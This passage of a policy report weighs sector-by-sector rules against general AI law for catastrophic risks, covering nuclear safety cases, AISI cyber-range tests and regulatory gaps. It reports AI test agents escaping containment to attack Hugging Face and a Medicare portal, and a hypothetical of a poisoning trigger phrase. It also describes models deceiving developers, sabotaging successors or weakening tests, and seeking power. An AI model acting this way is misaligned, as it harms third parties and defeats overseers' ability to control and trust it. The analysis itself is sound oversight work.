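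4. It shows that the plant stays safe if the AI fails, and keeps monitoring the AI afterwards, because new data or retraining can change how it behaves.

The operator needs more proof when a failure would be more serious or the AI acts more independently. An AI tool that helps design a safety system could do great harm through a hidden error, but engineers have time to check its work. An AI system that controls a reactor from moment to moment may leave no time for checking, so either it must work properly or something more reliable must be able to stop it.

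The three regulators acknowledge a major obstacle to relying on the AI itself: nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. They also think that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide much assurance. The safety of the plant therefore has to come from the equipment around the AI. A simple formula shows how this can work:

accidents per year = dangerous AI errors per year × chance that the protection fails

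Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI controller pushes a reactor towards an unsafe condition once a year, and that a separate, conventional shutdown system fails once in 10,000 times it is needed. An accident would then happen about once in 10,000 years. If the operator had badly misjudged the AI and it made ten such errors a year, accidents would happen about once in 1,000 years. A well-understood shutdown system can therefore keep accidents rare even if the operator is very wrong about the AI. If AI also ran the shutdown system, nobody could calculate either accident rate.

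As with missile-warning sensors, the calculation works only if the two failures are independent. Nuclear engineers therefore use redundancy (more than one system for the same job), diversity (systems that work in different ways) and physical separation. The three regulators expect these principles to remain useful for AI. They also warn that a shared flaw could affect AI systems at several reactors.

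Operators can also limit an AI component's authority. For example, conventional equipment might keep a pump between 40% and 60% of full speed whatever the AI commands. This works well if every permitted speed is safe. The AI could still damage the pump by switching rapidly between those limits, so the operator might also need to limit how quickly the speed can change.

An AI system can increase the risk without controlling any equipment. The three regulators imagine one that analyses maintenance records and recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop forces the reactor to shut down. If the shutdown system were needed three times a year instead of once, accidents in the example above would become three times as likely. A regulator that examined only AI in the reactor's controls would miss this risk.

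People are a less dependable backup than equipment. Reactor staff can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but they can't do this with a neural network. Automation bias may also lead them to stop checking an AI that usually works well. The paper suggests alarms that warn staff when the AI's performance is questionable, and training them to take back control.

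The paper also recommends using the simplest technology that will do the job, and acknowledges that some uses of AI may be too dangerous to justify. Other uses could make workers safer. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material inside a sealed box might occasionally make a mistake, but it would spare workers from radiation exposure.

### Later nuclear guidance

In October 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC says the review found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification.

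That conclusion is reasonable for AI that has conventional protection around it, since the old rules already cover what happens when a component fails. It is less convincing for AI in the protection system itself, because the rules can't provide the missing method for measuring its reliability. The NRC's newer project with France and Germany is about how regulators can use language-processing software to analyse incident reports from nuclear plants, so it doesn't address that problem.

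### Water systems have much weaker supervision

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them run by small towns. A 2018 federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their facilities, including automated systems, every five years. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done the assessment, but they don't have to submit it. A utility could therefore use AI to control its chlorine pumps without having to show the EPA that this was safe.

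The EPA tried to strengthen supervision in 2023 by telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry groups sued, and the EPA withdrew the policy after a court suspended it. In 2024 the agency reported that over 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements of the 2018 law.

A small town can't afford a nuclear-style safety case for its water system, so copying the nuclear rules would be a mistake. But it could install a pump that physically can't add a dangerous amount of chlorine. A rule requiring this would be easy to check and wouldn't need to define AI. It would also protect the town from hackers, because neither a faulty program nor a hostile one could make the pump exceed its limit.

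### What the British hacking tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, called "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

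Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the second of AISI's two ranges as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which makes it more relevant to infrastructure. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that range, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

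These results don't show that a model could shut down a defended power grid. The simulated networks were small, the models started with access to them, and no security staff tried to stop the attack. The models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real power station may have manual controls and protective equipment that a hacker can't reach through the network.

Active defenders could make a large difference. Suppose that they have a 5% chance of stopping an attack at each of 32 steps. The chance that a model gets past all of them is:

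0.95³² ≈ 19%

A model that succeeds 60% of the time without defenders would then succeed about 12% of the time. But if an attacker tried 20 utilities with equally good defences, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 92%. These figures are invented, but they show why a country can't rely on the average quality of its utilities' defences.

AISI later built a better-protected range, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

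Zero Energy simulated a company's research network, not a power station. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had also switched off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

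The test is still alarming. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Safeguards on commercial models may also give only temporary protection, because criminals can run open-weight models without safeguards. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and it found a smaller gap in later tests.

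An AI-powered hack of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions left some of its online services down for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### What security rules require of operators

Infrastructure-security laws mostly require operators to defend themselves, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. The table gives the main examples.

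| Place | Rule in force | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards | Owners and operators of the main electricity grid | Control access, fix software flaws, plan for recovery |
| United States | NRC cybersecurity rule | Nuclear power stations | Protect safety, security and emergency systems from cyberattack |
| European Union | NIS2 Directive, through national laws | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water and health | Manage risks, including those from suppliers; give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours |
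| United Kingdom | NIS Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services such as energy, water, transport and health, and some digital companies | Take proportionate security measures; report serious incidents within 72 hours |

The United States has no single equivalent of the European directive, so protection depends heavily on the industry. It has also lost part of its system for sharing warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that a 2015 law under which companies and the government voluntarily shared signs of cyberattacks expired on January 30, 2026. In April, Congress was considering whether to renew it. The FY2026 defence act requires a security policy for AI, but only for the Pentagon's own systems.

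The EU's cybersecurity rules, known as NIS2, are broader, but national governments were slow to adopt them. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission formally warned 19 member states that they had not fully put the rules into national law. The EU's AI Act also classes some AI used in infrastructure as high-risk, but the duties attached to that category don't apply yet. In the UK, a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced in November 2025 would extend the country's 2018 cybersecurity regulations to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT.

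These laws cover operators' defences, so they can apply to attacks by AI without mentioning it. But they may give operators too long to fix vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-connected systems "within hours, not days". The CIP standards have long given American grid operators 35 days to assess a security update, and another 35 to install it or make a plan to reduce the risk.

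Grid operators have a good reason for some of this delay, since a faulty update could cut off the power. A regulator could instead require them to isolate a vulnerable system within hours and give them longer to repair it. The NCSC advises organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need internet access, and to be able to isolate a compromised system while keeping critical services running.

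Recovery deserves as much attention as prevention. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. A sector regulator can require operators to keep staff who know how to do this, and in some industries it can let them add the cost to customers' bills. Money is an obstacle, as Woollacott (2026) suggests in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* by urging infrastructure organisations to "invest a great deal more".

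### When the developer is outside the victim's sector

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part.

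In another case, an AI agent opened files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Ukrainian UNIAN news report *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* lists Australia's health ministry among the real targets of agents that went beyond their test environments.

Both incidents show the limits of a regulator that supervises only the victim. Australian authorities could have required stronger access controls on the Medicare portal, but they had not issued the AI developer a licence that they could revoke when it failed to contain its agent. Hugging Face had no regulator closely comparable to a nuclear regulator, and even a strict one could only have ordered the company to improve its own security.

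The most direct way to prevent the Hugging Face attack was to isolate OpenAI's agents properly, and only an authority with power over OpenAI could have required that. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on risks from internal use, but it does not let the state refuse permission for a dangerous test. The EU's AI Act imposes security duties on developers of the most capable models, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the attack. Criminal laws against hacking generally require intent, so they are poorly suited to containment failures.

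Agents took unsanctioned actions in AISI's own tests, which shows that technical expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. A rule on containing dangerous tests should therefore cover government laboratories as well as companies.

Such a rule could borrow the nuclear principle of independent layers of protection. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the internet switched off, so the router mistake that gave the models too much access inside the simulation did not let them reach the internet. The rule could similarly require developers to maintain two separate barriers between their agents and the internet, have someone outside the testing team check both, and warn possible victims as soon as either failed.

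## When does a sector rule work better than a general AI law?

A nuclear regulator can stop an operator from installing AI until the operator shows that the plant will stay safe. Supporters of sector rules want to use similar authority in other fields instead of waiting for a general AI law. They make five main arguments, though some support a well-designed general law almost as strongly.

### The arguments for sector rules

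One argument for sector rules is that regulators know their own hazards. An aviation authority has studied decades of crashes, and a new AI agency would have to learn from that authority. Wang and colleagues add that fields handle uncertainty differently. Biological weapons control calls for precautions before anyone has proved a danger, while copyright law relies on detailed tests of originality and fair use. A single AI policy for both could lose what each field has learned. But a regulator can understand a hazard without understanding AI. The nuclear regulators of three countries, for example, have no method for calculating how often an AI component will fail.

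Existing regulators also have powers and penalties they can use now, whereas a new agency would need a statute, staff and probably several court cases before companies took it seriously. But many of these powers apply too late. In *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a member asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block a risky AI system before deployment. Narayan cited the legal conditions on automated decisions about people, and said that regulators mostly check compliance after release. He did not mention the nuclear regulator, which can block a system before deployment. Existing powers therefore help much more in some sectors than in others.

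A narrow ban can be precise. Officers can understand "only a person may order a launch" more easily than a duty to take reasonable care. But people may obey a ban's wording and still defeat its purpose. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers responded by switching to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky. This objection is strongest against rules that name a technique, because a rule that names a decision is harder to avoid by changing the software.

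The need to spare harmless uses of AI is a better argument for proportionate rules than for sector rules. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) contrasts a chatbot that summarises an article with the same chatbot giving medical advice. Sector rules can treat these uses differently, but so can a general law that sets lighter duties for low-risk uses, as the EU's AI Act does. Sector rules also create burdens, since a company that sells one product to banks, hospitals and schools may have to satisfy several regulators. British companies told the government that the lack of cross-cutting rules caused uncertainty and inconsistency.

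The last argument for a sector rule is that rivals may agree on one dangerous use when they can't agree on AI as a whole, as the United States and China did on nuclear launch decisions in 2024. A narrow agreement leaves commercial competition alone, so each side gives up less. It may also change less, because governments are most willing to give up things they never planned to do. A narrow subject doesn't guarantee success either, as the long talks on autonomous weapons show. But broad agreements can also stall. In February 2026, a committee member told Narayan that none of the signatories had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, 18 months after Britain signed it.

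### Is AI like nuclear technology?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject this model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel whose members share materials for energy and withhold them from countries that want bombs. A cartel needs to control something outsiders can't get elsewhere.

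They see three differences between AI and nuclear technology:

- AI has uses in almost every field, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons.
- AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. A few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, but smugglers have moved chips into China, and anyone can copy a trained model once they have it.
- Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

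Horowitz and Kahn would instead update the institutions that already govern each use of AI, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

The second difference matters most for preventing catastrophes, and it is a good reason to doubt that any agency could contain AI permanently. Temporary control might still be useful. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain time, and governments could use that time to secure power grids or make every DNA supplier screen its orders.

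Rejecting an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA doesn't show that sector rules are enough, because a country could regulate its own AI developers without one. The FDA is also an awkward example to use in arguing that sector rules are enough. It generally requires companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and a similar rule for frontier models would be stricter than almost any AI law in force.

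Horowitz and Kahn's weakest comparison is between AI and physics PhDs, which can also help a country acquire weapons but which nobody regulates like weapons. A PhD takes years and trains one person, while a model can advise thousands of people at once. They made a stronger point in June 2025, when they called it uncertain whether AI helps unskilled people build such weapons. The laboratory trial with novices that summer didn't settle the question.

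### Three conditions for regulating the technology itself

Wang and colleagues also prefer to regulate uses, but for a different reason. Programs that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants make decisions about people, so they share risks such as discrimination, and one law can sensibly cover them all. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, draft contracts and fix code. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, so rules for the model itself tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". On this view, a horizontal law suits older, narrower AI better than it suits general-purpose models.

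Their exception for rules aimed at a technology has three conditions, and they give examples for each:

1. Other rules are impractical. Regulators can't wait for a meltdown to show that a reactor was unsafe, so they write detailed rules for nuclear plants and materials.
2. The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. Image generators let people make fake sexual images of real people cheaply and in huge numbers, which might justify compulsory filters.
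3. The benefits outweigh the costs. Some American states and cities have judged that facial recognition meets this test and have banned certain uses.

Catastrophic misuse of general-purpose models may qualify, but for biology, regulators would have to weigh the benefits to medical research against the help that models give novices and, separately, the help they give experts. The second condition is also hard to apply to catastrophes because there are so few past cases. Laboratory trials and simulated cyberattacks would have to supply most of the evidence that a harm is plausible.

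The conditions can also lead to different answers for different uses of the same model. Biology partly meets the first condition, because screening DNA orders works whatever software the buyer used, but hacking has no equivalent chokepoint.

### Should regulators trust test scores?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI should be regulated by application because safety tests can't be trusted to predict how a model will behave in use. It compares AI with cars. Engineers understand the physics of a crash, so a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at 60. Nobody understands neural networks well enough to make similar inferences.

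To test this, they took 160 harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 slightly different ways, for example by changing capital letters. They gave these to 11 language models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between the best and worst wording, and for one by as much as 20%. Some models refused a request in one wording and answered it in another.

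The experiment shows that one safety score can mislead, but the models were fairly small, and the gap between the best and worst of 20 wordings is larger than the typical difference between wordings. Refusing a harmful request is also a very different task from reading radar signals.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose two tiers. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, would need human oversight and audits of real results. Low-risk uses, such as summarising text, would mainly need clear warnings to users.

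This plan is a weaker case for sector rules than it first appears, because a general law can also sort uses into tiers, and an air force's own tests could be as misleading as a developer's. Audits of real results also work much better for frequent, small errors than for catastrophes. A hospital can compare thousands of diagnoses with what happened to the patients, but a government can't learn its rate of mistaken nuclear launches this way. If tests are unreliable, it is safer to rely on conventional protection around the AI, as the nuclear industry does. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that human oversight can fail, and call for research on how to keep experts from approving AI output without scrutiny.

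### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In March 2023, a British government white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The government chose not to create an AI regulator or pass an AI law, and the principles had no legal force. Ministers argued that regulators could adapt the principles to each field, and that rigid legislation would slow innovation and soon become outdated.

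The white paper conceded that many AI risks "do not fall neatly into the remit of one individual regulator", including AI biosecurity and existential risks from artificial general intelligence. The government therefore knew from the start that its approach had a gap around catastrophes. The government planned a central team to monitor such risks and suggest changes to regulators' powers.

The approach produced some results within a year. According to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the competition authority had reviewed the market for general-purpose models and the privacy regulator had updated its guidance on AI. The government asked several regulators to publish AI strategies by the end of April 2024 and offered £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at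 least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI, so an equal split of the £10 million would have given each less than £800,000.

Britain's most useful step against catastrophic risk was setting up what is now the AI Security Institute, which isn't a sector regulator. It tests frontier models before release, but only because developers agree to it. By February 2024, ministers themselves were arguing for binding duties on the few companies that develop the most capable models. The next government promised a bill, but a witness said in October 2025 that the consultation on it had been delayed, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

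Narayan still defended a "sector-led" system in February 2026. He argued that the law should treat AI like any other statistical method, and that the institute already had better access to unreleased models than any other body in the world. Asked whether officials had analysed the gaps in AI regulation, he said he had not seen a single analysis covering all of AI. As an example of a gap they had found, he said some chatbots might fall outside Britain's online safety law, so the government had sought powers to include them. The system can evidently fix a gap once somebody notices it, but with catastrophic risks the first sign of a gap might be the disaster itself.

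In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a general AI bill and a single statutory regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the existing law as "patchy and confused". The bill would ban some uses, require prior approval for other high-risk systems, and place duties on developers as well as users. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of artificial general intelligence among the possible bans. It also reports the privacy regulator's view that AI's challenges to privacy are not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

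Other politicians were already divided. Lord Harper, a member of the previous government, opposed a single AI regulator in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, rejected the "partial domain-specific approach" and asked for a cross-cutting law. Ministers had two months to answer the committee (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), but as of early December they do not appear to have replied.

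The committee mostly studied discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so its report is only indirect evidence about catastrophes. Its finding that regulators generally can't test AI before release is more directly relevant. But Britain combined sector regulation with voluntary principles and little funding, which may explain much of the system's weakness. A well-funded regulator with a binding rule might do far better.

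### One warning classifier under two rules

Suppose a defence ministry installs a classifier that labels its satellite signals as "attack" or "no attack". One possible rule is a ban under which only a person may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Another is a general duty under which anyone who develops or uses AI must identify serious risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and keep checking. Suppose also that the duty applies to armed forces, although the best-known general AI laws exclude them.

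| Failure | Ban | General duty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers connect the classifier directly to the launch system | Catches it | Probably catches it, unless the ministry successfully argues that automatic retaliation is safer |
| A general switches on automatic launch during a crisis | Catches it | Uncertain, because he can argue that waiting was riskier |
| The ministry replaces the AI with a simple automatic trigger | Catches it | Misses it, because the trigger isn't AI |
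| The classifier mistakes a research rocket for a missile | Misses it | Catches it if the tests included similar rockets |
| An update makes the classifier less accurate | Misses it | Catches it if the ministry tests each update |
| An officer approves every alarm without checking | Misses it | Catches it if the duty covers staff as well as software |

The ban addresses failures of authority, while the duty mostly addresses failures of accuracy and supervision. The hardest case for both rules is an officer who approves every alarm. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports the committee's view that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to question the result. A ministry could train its officers and still undermine their independence by punishing one who delays a warning.

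How much each rule helps depends on what the ministry would have done without it. In the earlier missile-warning example, the classifier gives a false alarm once every ten years, or once every hundred years if the duty leads the ministry to improve it. Suppose that if people make the decision, they launch on one false alarm in a hundred. The table uses these invented numbers to show how often a mistaken launch would happen.

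| | Software launches automatically | People decide |
|---|---|---|
| Without the duty | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| With the duty | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |

If the ministry was going to automate the launch, the ban alone would make mistaken launches a hundred times rarer, and the duty alone would make them ten times rarer. If the ministry was always going to leave the decision to people, the ban would change nothing and the duty would still help. Let q be the chance that the ministry would automate without a ban. The two rules are equally good when:

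0.01q + 0.0001(1 − q) = 0.001

The left side is the average number of mistaken launches per year with only the duty, and the right side is the average with only the ban. This gives q ≈ 9%. If q is higher than that, the ban is the better single rule, and if it is lower, the duty is better. Almost no government says it wants automatic launch, so q may be low in peacetime, but it could rise if a government began to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

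These figures assume that the ministry obeys both rules fully. In practice, a breach of the ban would be easier to recognise than a breach of the duty, because lawyers can argue for years about which steps were reasonable. The duty doesn't have to come from a general AI law. The safety case for a nuclear power station is a duty to manage risk within one sector, and a defence ministry could require something similar for its warning systems.

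### Conditions that favour a sector rule

A sector rule is likely to be the better tool when four conditions hold:

- The people who could cause the harm already answer to the field's authority. The operator of a power station does, but a foreign hacker does not.
- The authority can act before the harm happens, and has staff who can judge evidence about AI.
- The rule can describe a decision or a physical result, so that nobody can avoid it by switching to different software.
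- AI can't easily remove the obstacle on which the rule relies. Wang and colleagues describe three ways it might: by combining several difficult steps into one, by finding a method that uses uncontrolled materials, or by making slow work quick and cheap.

Civil nuclear power meets all four conditions as long as conventional equipment protects the reactor. Nuclear command easily meets the first and third, but the second is doubtful because the government would be enforcing the rule against itself. DNA screening currently meets the fourth fairly well, but it would lose much of its value if AI made it possible to produce a dangerous pathogen without ordering DNA.

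## Which dangers does a sector-by-sector system miss?

A sector regulator's power usually begins when a bank, hospital or power station starts using AI. Some dangers arise earlier or outside any supervised organisation: flaws in a model that many sectors share, harm while a developer is training a model or using it internally, stolen or openly released models, and loss of human control. The main argument for regulating AI models or the companies that build them is that a regulator with authority over developers could act sooner against most of these dangers.

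### One flaw in every sector

An attacker could plant text on the internet that trains a model to malfunction when it encounters a certain phrase. If the developer trains on this text without noticing it, banks, hospitals and water companies might build the model into their software, and their regulators might find that it works well in ordinary tests. The attacker could then spread the phrase and make all these systems fail at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an attack like this could do enormous damage even if the model had no dangerous abilities.

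Sector regulators lack power at the start of this chain, because they generally can't inspect the training data or order the developer to repair the model. Each can only tell its own companies to stop using it. If ten regulators each had a 20% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one of them found it would be:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If each regulator that found a flaw protected only its own sector, an average of two sectors out of ten would be protected. A single discovery could protect all ten if the developer had a duty to fix the flaw and warn its customers.

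Regulators could get part of this benefit by sharing what they find. Some can also look beyond the companies they normally supervise. In the EU, financial supervisors can inspect technology suppliers they have designated as critical to banks and insurers. But they are looking for risks to finance, and have little reason to test whether the same supplier's model would endanger a water system.

### Harm before any sector uses the model

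Companies often use their own AI systems before selling them, or without ever selling them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. They have a strong incentive to do so because these systems could speed up AI research. OpenAI set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028, and it says it has met the first.

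The internal version of a model can be riskier than the public one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that employees often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Employees may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Harm could then develop as follows:

1. During training, a model acquires a tendency to deceive people, and the developer's tests miss it.
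2. Researchers use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor.
3. The model puts a hidden flaw in the successor, or weakens a test that would have revealed the problem.
4. The developer sells the successor to hospitals and banks.
5. Sector regulators examine how the hospitals and banks use it.

No sector regulator has power before step 4, and the model that caused the problem may never leave the company. Step 2 could also harm people outside the company, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The more deceptive behaviour in step 3 is less certain. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but they note that experts disagree about what this implies for real use.

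Regulators may not know that an internal system exists, because internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, outside research and press coverage that follow a public release. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials can demand information about a system only if they already know which company to ask, and often what to ask for.

In other industries, sector regulators can act before a product reaches customers. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear inspectors work on site and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing. Governments have mostly not given anyone similar power over AI development. In 2023 the British peer Lord Clement-Jones criticised his government for "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator", as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman report in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). A government could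 treat AI development as a sector and create a regulator for it, but that regulator would enforce horizontal law, because its rules would affect models used in every field.

Sector rules cover some internal uses of AI. For example, if a developer used its own model to trade shares, a financial regulator could investigate the trading.

### Copies that nobody supervises

Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and enough computing power can run it. A thief who copied the weights could train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then use it to plan attacks. Sector regulators oversee organizations such as banks and laboratories, so they would lose track of the stolen copy once it left the developer. These regulators can still protect likely victims and control dangerous materials.

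In a 2024 opinion article for Verdict, the head of an AI company called this a gap in the sector approach and warned that developers also keep versions of general models without safety training, which criminals could steal. Meta's LLaMA model had already leaked in 2023.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* agrees with the Verdict article that oversight has to start before deployment, because someone might steal a model before its developer releases it. It recommends a compute threshold that rises over time, so that the rules cover only a few frontier systems. The Verdict article instead recommends that the EU lower its threshold, because people could also use less advanced models to do harm.

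A rising threshold keeps the burden small, but a dangerous model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. The threshold should therefore rise only as society's defences improve, for instance once most DNA suppliers screen their orders. A low threshold would be safer but would cover many more companies, including some whose models pose little danger.

Unlike theft, open release is the developer's choice, and it benefits researchers and small companies, who can study and adapt the model. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule meant to prevent catastrophic misuse of open weights must apply before release.

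### Loss of control

Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. In the sudden version, a developer builds an AI system that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. The system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, and it eventually uses it against humanity, perhaps with biological weapons and drones. Chin acknowledges that people who worry about this outcome usually argue that it would happen by default and don't describe the physical steps. He takes his own example from a fictional scenario, so there is little evidence for the later steps.

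Sector rules could help at those later steps. A DNA supplier that screened its orders would also screen one placed by an AI system, and a well-protected power grid would be harder to take over. But no sector regulator could stop the developer from building the system or order its shutdown. Chin therefore places most safeguards at the beginning, such as halting development when AI approaches dangerous levels of automated research. Safeguards at the end are less dependable, because a system much more capable than people might find a way around them.

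In the gradual version, companies replace workers with AI because AI is cheaper. Many people lose their incomes, and society comes to depend on systems that it can't easily turn off. Each company's decision may be lawful and reasonable, so regulators might have no violation to punish.

Chin compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading programs helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares before prices recovered, all in less than half an hour. Financial regulators were able to respond with new automatic trading halts because the crash happened in their sector, but nobody has equivalent authority over automation across the whole economy.

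Rules for developers wouldn't solve gradual loss of control either, because it would arise from abilities that customers want. Chin expects most of the remedies to involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs. Sector regulation does miss this danger, but that is a stronger argument for changing economic policy than for having an AI regulator.

### How a weak sector rule can reduce safety

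Sector rules can also do harm themselves if they are too weak, according to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. Their model has a regulator, a general developer that makes the AI, and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The product has a level of performance and a level of safety. The game proceeds in this order:

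1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer invests in performance and safety, or drops out.
4. The specialist improves the product further, or drops out. If it stays, the finished product must meet its minimum.
5. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue. If either dropped out, both get nothing.

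The simplest version leaves out performance. Suppose that revenue equals the final level of safety, s, and that the companies split it equally. The developer brings safety up to a level g, and the specialist raises it from g to s. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

developer's profit = 0.5s − g²

specialist's profit = 0.5s − (s − g)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 of safety, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

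Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is below the product's existing level of 0.5. The developer can now contribute nothing to safety and rely on the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist still makes a small profit of 0.04, so it stays. The developer earns 0.2, slightly more than before, and safety falls to 0.4.

The developer couldn't have gained this way without the rule. If it had done nothing, the specialist would have added only 0.25, and the developer's profit would have been 0.125.

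The table applies the paper's formulas to several sets of rules, keeping the equal split.

| Developer's minimum | Specialist's minimum | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, a minimum safety level that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer earns more by investing as much as it did without regulation. Above it, the product has to be safer than it was without regulation.

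Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety minimum will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. If the minimum is just below the level of safety the companies would choose without regulation, the developer loses very little revenue by letting safety fall to the minimum and saves much more in costs.

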